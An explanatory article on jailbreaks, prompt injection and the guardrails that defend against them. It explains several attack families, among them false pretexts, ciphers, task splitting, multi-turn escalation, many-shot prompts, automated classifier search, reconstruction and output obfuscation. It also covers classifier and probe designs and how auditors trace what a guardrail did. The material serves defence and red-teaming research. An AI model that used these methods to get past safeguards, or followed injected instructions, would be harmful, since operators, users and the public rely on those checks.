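# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and production guardrails: how the guardrails are tested and how auditors establish what they did

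## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrails: the basic ideas

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are the two main ways of making a deployed language model do what the business running it meant to prevent. (A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.) A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets the model to produce what its safeguards should stop, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's, and it is often in a web page or email that the model reads while doing another task. Businesses protect against both with guardrails, which are checks outside the model's own training that can block or change an input, an output or an action while the system runs. Nobody can work out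 a guardrail's error rate from its design, so people attack guardrails before an incident to see how often they fail, and keep records so that someone can find out afterwards what the guardrails did.

An online shop might run its support desk with an assistant, made up of a language model and some ordinary software around it. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to £200. The shop is called the operator because it deploys the model and writes its standing instructions. The customer is the user. The company that trained the model also has its own rules.

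### What the model receives

When an email arrives, the shop's software assembles one long text. It starts with the standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, followed by the email and then anything the assistant has fetched, such as the order record or a courier's delivery note. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts one token after another until it has completed a reply or a request to a tool such as the refund system.

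The stream does contain labels. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its downloadable gpt-oss models, special tokens mark the start, role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) and end of each message. When a tool returns a result, the software appends it to the same stream and runs the model again on all of it.

The labels also determine whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer"), then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated some. The model should therefore treat a command inside a delivery note only as information about what the note contains.

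But the model has only learned this ranking, and nothing outside the model enforces it. In SQL injection, a similar-looking problem in databases, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and a careless program pastes it into a query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine never runs a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no place to put such a fix, because it only predicts the next token and does not process instructions and data differently.

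*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives some direct evidence of what happens to role labels inside a model. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. They trained it on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so it could learn only from the labels. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the labels were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was relabelled as the user's words. In this conversation, the style of a passage counted for far more than its label. This was one conversation on one fairly small model, but the researchers found the same pattern in other models. Role confusion also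 mattered for attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, 2% succeeded in the group where the probe measured the least role confusion, and 70% in the group where it measured the most.

Operators can add their own marks to a prompt, such as delimiters, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and describes the open problem as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences of this kind, one that sets text apart with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated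 search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space without an enforced separation between them. A better mark therefore cannot close the gap entirely in such models. The proof does not establish how rare a developer can make successful attacks, and it would not apply to a future architecture that enforced a separation. A company that deploys a current model must accept a failure rate above zero and will want to know roughly what that rate is.

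### Who attacks whom

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who carries out the attack and whose intent it violates. In a jailbreak, as Nasr and colleagues define it, the user works against the intent of the system's designer. In a prompt injection, a third party makes the system act against its user's intent. The usual harms also differ. Jailbreaks are mostly used to obtain content that is dangerous to the public, while injections are usually used to harm particular people, such as by leaking their data or sending emails in their name.

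A customer who coaxes the shop's assistant into writing something that both the shop and the model's maker forbid is jailbreaking it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the model reads while working. For example, an honest customer might forward a message in which a marketplace seller has hidden an instruction to send the refund elsewhere. The seller, a third party, is then using the customer's email against both the customer and the shop. Attackers have many such channels. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

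The two attackers also need different kinds of access. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a jailbreaker needs to be able to query the model, while an indirect injector needs control of a resource that the model will later take in, and may never interact with the system. The model should refuse a jailbreak attempt by the user it is serving, but if it encounters an indirect injection, it should keep serving the user and ignore the planted text.

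Many attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. For example, a customer can write an email that poses as a notice from the shop's own management. This is a user working against the operator, so it is a jailbreak if the aim is forbidden output. But it also works as an injection does, by passing off untrusted text as trusted. NIST calls this direct prompt injection and groups it with jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks". Ye and colleagues use a slightly different definition, counting a jailbreak as prompt injection only when it impersonates a role with higher authority. Many jailbreaks don't impersonate anyone.

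The confusion between the terms comes partly from their history. "Jailbreak" originally referred to removing a phone manufacturer's built-in restrictions. Prompt injection was discovered before its name was settled. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* dates the company's private warning to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. The name spread that September, when the programmer Simon Willison proposed it by analogy with SQL injection. His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) collected two cases, one in which a model followed an instruction in a sentence it was supposed to translate, and another in which strangers got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to repeat its instructions. In both, the attacker was the person talking to the model, so the definition by parties, though useful, is not the original one.

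Willison has kept to a different test, which depends on how the software builds its prompt. If the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, an attack through that join is prompt injection; an attack on the safety filters built into the model is a jailbreak. Maxime reproduces these definitions in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. They date from around the time Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison had already applied the test in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, faulting an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for classing jailbreaks as prompt injection. The two tests give different results when, for example, a customer gets the shop's assistant to recite its confidential instructions. Willison's test classes this as an injection, while the test based on the parties classes it as a jailbreak.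 Willison's test is probably better for a programmer looking for the flaw. The parties matter more when working out what happened in an incident, because an investigator has to know whether the customer named on the account is the suspect or the victim.

### Three layers of protection

The first layer is the model's own training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests whoever makes them, and to give each source of text the right amount of trust. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, covers a situation almost identical to the shop's. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and not follow them directly. The document also covers the fake management notice. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should give it only a user's level of trust, unless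 it asks for more caution, in which case Claude can comply.

An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never refund more than £200", also belongs to this layer, although people often mistake it for a guardrail. It works only to the extent that the model has learned to obey it. OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format makes a similar point about the layout of an answer. Describing the layout in the prompt influences the output, but a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the layout with separate code while the model generates.

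Guardrails are the second layer, and they run alongside the model. The shop has two. One is a classifier, a trained model that scores text as permitted or forbidden. It checks both what goes into the assistant and what comes out, and blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless customer requests that the classifier blocks. The other is a rule check on refunds, a few lines of ordinary code between the assistant and the payment system that reject any refund above £200.

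The classifier is itself a statistical model of language, so an attacker can search for wording that it scores too low. The rule check takes in a number, and no wording will make £900 less than £200. This resistance to wording is the main attraction of the approach in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies. The paper argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, with every request for an action passing through a check that the model cannot bypass. David C similarly advises assuming that attackers can confuse the model and putting the effort into safeguards that limit what it can do.

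The rule still allows a £180 refund to the wrong person, even when it works as written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges the general difficulty that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what its authors intended. The shop could write a tighter rule, such as allowing refunds only to the card used for the purchase. But each such rule also blocks some customers with a good reason for an exception, and none can establish whether the parcel arrived broken.

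Monitoring after the fact is the third layer. People or programs search logs for signs of abuse, then close accounts, correct thresholds or call in an investigator. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and its use of tools. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early. Monitoring will not recover a refund the shop has already paid, but it may prevent more of them. It also leaves evidence, provided the shop logged its guardrails' decisions as well as the conversation between the customer and the assistant.

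### Red teams and auditors

A shop with all three layers in place still has two things to find out, and it needs different people for each.

Red teams are people or programs with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. To estimate how often a guardrail fails, they have to use adaptive attacks, which they change in response to the particular defence. Developers' own figures can greatly understate the failure rate. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop almost every attack, and nothing in the designs suggested otherwise, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

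An auditor uses evidence to check afterwards whether a safeguard existed and worked as its owner claims. Suppose the shop's red team sends 500 adapted attacks to the classifier and 15 get through, a failure rate of 3% for those attacks against that version. A month later, an attack email gets a £180 refund sent to a stranger. The auditor can't work out why from the 3% rate. The classifier may have scored the email just under the threshold, or it may have timed out and let the email through, which engineers call failing open. Someone may have switched it off that morning to clear a backlog, or an old version may have been running. Each cause calls for a different repair and may put the blame on a different party. To tell which one occurred, the auditor needs a stored record of the check on that email.

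The record, by contrast, can establish that the classifier ran at 14:02, in its current version, and passed the email, but not how many of the next hundred attacks it would pass. Months of clean logs don't establish that number either, since it may be that nobody competent has tried. Even the simple rule check needs both testing and auditing. A red team looks for a route to the payment system that bypasses the check, and an auditor has to establish whether this particular £180 went through the check.

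## How jailbreaks get past a guarded model

A jailbreak of a guarded model succeeds only if the model complies, no guardrail is triggered, and the answer is still useful. Many attacks meet only one or two of these conditions, and someone posting a screenshot online only needs a reply that sounds harmful. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement about how easy jailbreaking is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a red teamer who has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic says that jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter and really hard in some company papers.

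Getting the model to comply is usually easier than getting past its classifiers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading models, used a basic human-written jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals and focused their effort on getting past the classifiers.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful answer is also relevant, detailed and accurate. Many attacks fail that test even when nothing blocks them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took a sample of prompts that red teamers had sent to a guarded model and gave them to a model that hadn't been trained to refuse. Only about 16% drew answers with at least half the expected detail, probably because the red teamers had changed the questions' meaning while trying to get them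 past the safeguards.

### The main families

In false framing, the attacker lies about who is asking or why, or asks the model to play a character who has no rules. This mostly exploits limits in the model's training. The model cannot check the story, and honest people make similar requests for good reasons. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which can conflict with the training to refuse. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker got full compliance from Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of five. Each time, it succeeded with its first message, using a false academic or professional pretext. Five conversations per model are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a simple pretext could still work on leading models in early 2026.

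Framing is less effective against a classifier that checks for harmful content regardless of the stated reason for the request. Well-known persona prompts such as "God-Mode" don't disguise the harmful request, and Sharma and colleagues found no such prompts among the successful attacks on their classifiers.

Disguised wording hides the request itself in a cipher, an unusual script, a euphemism or an innocent-sounding paraphrase. The classifier may miss the request because its training may not have included that kind of text, and the model's training to refuse can fail for the same reason. The attack works only if the model interprets the disguise better than the classifier does. This is often realistic because operators want classifiers that are cheap to run. Anthropic, for example, has guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from the much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

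An attacker can also split a task into harmless-looking parts, ask about each one and combine the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this requires no trick, since the model ought to answer each question. A classifier that passes every part has therefore made no mistake. In *Magnet* (2026), the researchers ran each part in a fresh session, so the whole task never appeared in any one context. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers a harder case, where the defender cannot tell that the accounts belong together. Defending against splitting therefore depends mostly on monitoring, which has to connect requests across sessions and accounts. The attacker still has to divide the task sensibly, although a weaker language model can help with that. The gain also varies by subject. In the 2025 benchmark,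 splitting helped only modestly with cybersecurity questions, and less than with biology questions.

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with an innocent request and moves slightly further with each message in the same conversation, building on the model's previous replies. A check that reads only the latest message may miss the attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites a success rate above 70% for Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such figures are hard to compare because studies use different target behaviours, turn limits and judges of success.

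In *MultiBreak* (2026), attacks over several turns worked better than single messages with the same harmful aims, and the advantage grew with the number of turns. More turns also mean more text and more attempts, either of which might explain the advantage. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the factors separately, and found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries. A classifier that reads the whole conversation has a chance of noticing such an arrangement.

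Another method, many-shot jailbreaking, relies on a very long prompt. The attacker fills it with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question they want answered. Models pick up patterns from examples in their prompts, and enough examples can outweigh the training to refuse. But the final question and its answer are still in ordinary language, so a classifier can recognise them. Sharma and colleagues report that their output classifier stopped many attacks of this type.

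Finally, attackers can automate the search with a program that tries many variations of an attack, keeps the ones that do better and repeats. An early method used the internals of open models to find strings of characters that made a model comply when added to a request. The strings often worked on other models too, though *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* notes that the latest models resist them better. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses only whether the classifier blocked each attempt, and it found universal jailbreaks against classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. This kind of attack tests the classifier hardest, but it takes hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the classifier flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account for that many flagged queries, and AISI recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across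 traffic. Both companies have since added measures against the method.

### Reconstruction and output obfuscation

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers guarded against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the user's input, and a second read the output as the model produced it, without seeing the input. In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this separation (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

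In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful question into fragments and scatters them through something harmless, such as a large body of code. The attacker then instructs the model to reassemble the question and answer it. The input classifier finds no harmful sentence because the question is still in fragments when the prompt is checked. To catch the attack at this stage, the classifier would have to reassemble the question itself.

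The output classifier might still recognise the answer, so attackers can use output obfuscation, in which they get the model to disguise what it writes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers getting a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and others using metaphors and riddles. Some disguises can be decoded without the input, such as base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. But if the attacker has given the model a private code, the key is in the input, which the output classifier does not receive. The same paragraph about flavourings could come from a conversation about cooking or from one about a weapon. A classifier that receives only that paragraph must treat both cases the same way, so lowering its threshold to block the weapon conversation would also block the cooking one.

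Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the output unreadable by itself. But the input classifier has to recognise the attempt, and an attacker can hide instructions in fragments too. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the model starts to reply, because the reassembled text often looks like the ciphers that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block. They addressed this with a classifier that reads the output together with the input.

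### What disguise costs the attacker

When a jailbreak makes a model decode the question and encode its answer, the task gets harder and the answers usually get worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

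These losses may offer some protection, because a novice who gets wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure may not be able to tell which parts are wrong. But the losses from two fairly similar attacks differ by nearly 17 points, which suggests that the size of the loss depends on the particular disguise. If so, defenders can't count on a fixed amount of protection, and attackers can keep looking for a disguise with a smaller loss.

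Later results support that worry. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Under these jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost only 7.7%, partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the text this jailbreak adds misleads the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the addition and answer normally. They found no sign that versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did more damage to the answers.

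Jailbreaks still make models perform worse on some tasks, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Across the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, which used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent, some of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average. All the question sets were also harmless stand-ins for the information that attackers would want. Still, Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and the trend suggests that jailbreaks would reduce their performance less. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

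### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. The company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in this margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the behaviour that the classifiers exist to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of it. Anthropic assessed all the jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model reported by 30 June 2026 as minor.

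In high-risk domains, defenders concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs detailed help with most of those steps, and that the help must be reliable because they cannot check it. A narrow jailbreak might get the attacker through one step but not the next. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in the domain, much as if the model had no safeguards.

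Lowering an attacker's chance of success at each step can greatly reduce their chance of completing a task with many steps. The best red teamer in Sharma and colleagues' trial got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each of ten independent steps, they would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time. With a 95% chance at each step, they would do so about 60% of the time. The true difference is probably smaller, because real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can try again or fill a gap from a textbook. Sharma and colleagues present a slightly more detailed version of this model only as an illustration.

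The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where a single answer can do serious damage. Anthropic accepts that a narrow technique could be severe if, for instance, it revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software. Defenders also cannot assume that universal jailbreaks are out of reach, because AISI reports finding them in every system it tested. The expert time needed to find them has risen for some models and subjects.

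### Which jailbreaks still work

Zhu and colleagues also tested their 28 jailbreaks against the classifier that Anthropic was then using for biology. They applied each one to 25 harmful prompts on three guarded Claude models and counted how often the classifier failed to block the exchange. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking did so 92–100% of the time. An attack framed as an official exercise got past it 84% of the time on two of the models, but reduced the model's capability by 10–14%. Some elaborate ciphers got past it 52–92% of the time, but reduced capability by about a third.

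Familiar personas and simple ciphers mostly failed against this classifier in spring 2026, while automated search worked very well. These figures do not measure how often an attacker would get a usable harmful answer, because an exchange could count as evading the classifier even if the model refused, and Zhu and colleagues measured capability separately, on harmless questions. The older techniques should also work better where the classifier is weaker or absent.

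People misusing models often try something much simpler. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic, whose operator used Claude to help score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political criterion, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing material to anonymous sources. These changes required no technical skill, and they got around objections from the model itself, on a subject far from the weapons information that Constitutional Classifiers were built to block.

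Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these operations, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was generally available for only about two of the months covered, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it noticed.

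## How classifiers screen conversations

A classifier that guards a chat product has to check every message while the user waits for an answer, and nearly all messages are harmless. Developers therefore worry about cost and false positives almost as much as about attacks. Anthropic has published several generations of its classifier designs, although Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system.

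### One message through the system

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a guarded assistant how the body breaks down a particular poison. Before the model answers, a classifier scores the prompt. If the score is above the threshold, the model does not answer. Otherwise the model starts generating, and the system checks its output.

Checking the output is harder than checking the input because chat products stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. The classifier has to judge an unfinished answer, and the user may already have read part of it before the classifier flags it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier gave a new score after every token, and the system stopped the stream as soon as a score passed the threshold. Stopping in time also depends on the software around the classifier. In their red-teaming, they traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an implementation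 error that had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

The operator also has to choose what happens after a flag. The simplest option is to refuse or cut the answer off. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic mostly uses a fallback, in which a weaker model answers and the product tells the user about the switch. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic argued that users would find its answers far better than an outright refusal. By August, Claude Opus 5 was handling the flagged biology requests. The pharmacist would probably get an answer from Opus 5, because toxicology questions still trigger the fallback. The fallback is only safe if the weaker model can't give much dangerous help itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 adds that the company kept its older classifiers, which block harmful chemical and biological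 requests, alongside the new ones.

A person is too slow to step in while an answer streams, so human review happens later. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, in part to find false positives and attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses objected. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, describes a planned alternative in which customers store the data in their own cloud and, by default, do any human review themselves.

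### Training a classifier from written rules

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues described how to train a classifier without first collecting real cases of misuse. They began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons blocked categories such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed others such as explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. Without it, a classifier could learn to treat anything about chemistry as suspicious.

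The researchers then had a "helpful-only" language model, one that Anthropic had not trained to refuse, write the training data. It wrote questions covering every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each, and another model filtered out any refusals. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks, including long prompts and conversations over several turns. Finally, they added a large amount of harmless material from contractors to teach the classifier what normal use looks like.

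The input classifier was trained to label a whole prompt. The output classifier's task was harder because it had to predict, after each token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Training penalised the difference between its prediction at every token and the label of the finished answer.

A developer can update a classifier fairly quickly by changing a rule in its constitution, generating new examples and retraining. An outsider can also read the constitution to learn what the classifier is supposed to do, though not how well it does it.

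The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. These figures come from a later version with smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. In the paper's best-known test, red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype that refused far more often. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system achieved both sets of results, although the later version did well against jailbreaks in automated tests.

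### Reading the answer together with the question

In Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues closed the gap between the input and output classifiers by replacing both with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt on arrival, then rescores the conversation with each new batch of output tokens. It can store its work on the prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this job without special training.

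In red-teaming, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the pair of classifiers it replaced. But it took about 50% more compute to run, because it used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the output instead of a smaller one.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the large one, which makes the decision. If the small classifier misses an attack, the large one never sees it, which is more serious than a false alarm that uses some extra computing time without the user noticing. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data, and accepted that it would also pass on about 10%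 of ordinary traffic.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. Running the small one on all traffic and the large one on a tenth of it therefore costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what running the large one on everything would. With other improvements, including a more efficient large classifier, the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4. But the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so any further savings had to come mainly from that classifier.

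### A probe on the model's activations

The replacement was a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is a single list of the activations from all the layers at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The result, zₜ, is called a logit and can be any number. The second formula turns it into a probability of harm, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

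The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

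A probe that scores every token separately would raise many false alarms, since one odd word can produce a high score and a single flag ends the answer. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average logit is −3.25, which means a probability of harm of about 4%. The one high token alone would give a probability above 99.9%. If all sixteen tokens had a logit of 2, the average would also be 2, which means 88%. The averaged probe responds much more to a sustained run of suspicious text than to a single spike. In deployment, the researchers use an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

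Cunningham and colleagues also changed how training penalises mistakes. Two conversations can share the same harmless opening even though one later turns harmful. Each conversation has only one label, so ordinary training would treat the opening as harmful in one and harmless in the other, pushing the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on innocent text. The researchers instead weighted each token's penalty by the exponential of its averaged logit. With the setting they used, a token with an averaged logit of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one at −4. The probe can therefore score the opening of the harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives high scores later on. If it confidently raises an alarm in the harmless conversation, that mistake gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe's detection, and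 using both worked best.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions, and the attackers who wrote those exchanges were not adapting to the probe. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The Haiku classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with those of another, smaller classifier, so the probe and the Haiku classifier were more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

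The probe may have an advantage against disguised requests, though this is only a guess. The guarded model has to decode the request to answer it, so its activations may contain some trace of the decoded meaning that the probe could detect.

In the final design, the probe watches every exchange and escalates those above its threshold to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system bases its verdict on a combined score:

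z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Fable 5's safeguards have a similar structure. SC Media, drawing on the model's system card, describes a probe on the model's internal activations followed by a classifier that makes the final decision.

### What the newer system costs

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final design in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

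Both headline comparisons slightly overstate the improvement. The first uses the exchange classifier as its baseline, which needed more compute than any other design in the study. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction in compute is nearer 29-fold. The new architecture also accounts for less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it might seem, because the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

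| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the improvement on the 0.38% refusal figure therefore probably came from better training data or different thresholds. The final design refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but it used much less compute. If the rebuilt older design added roughly as much compute as the original's 23.7%, the new one would add less than 1%, little enough for a developer to run it on all traffic.

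### Filters from other developers

OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first stage looks for a subject, while theirs looks for jailbreak attempts. They quote OpenAI's description of a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology and sends only related content to a second check, which takes more compute. A biology question disguised as an official exercise is still about biology, so the classifier should still escalate it. The drawback is that it also escalates every student's biology homework. Fable 5's new classifiers also triggered on subjects at launch, but a trigger alone sent the user to the weaker model.

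A business that doesn't train its own models can use an open guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This language model checks a prompt or reply against a list of hazard categories and labels it safe or unsafe, naming the category for anything unsafe. The shop from the earlier example could download Llama Guard and run it alongside whichever assistant it uses. If the shop rents that assistant from another company, it can't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations.

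Attackers can download an open guard model and try as many variations of an attack as they like on their own computers, where nobody will see a suspicious run of blocked requests. Attackers looking for a way past Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers have to send their attempts to the company itself. But an open guard model also helps auditors, who can run the exact version a company used without needing the developer's cooperation.

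### Thresholds and the safety margin

Cunningham and colleagues mostly set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how many attacks the classifier caught at that threshold. A developer more worried about attacks can instead set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every known attack and accept the resulting false positives.

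Anthropic says that it gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. This margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories and explained how the classifiers should treat each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
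| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing malware | Allow, though the margin may still catch some |

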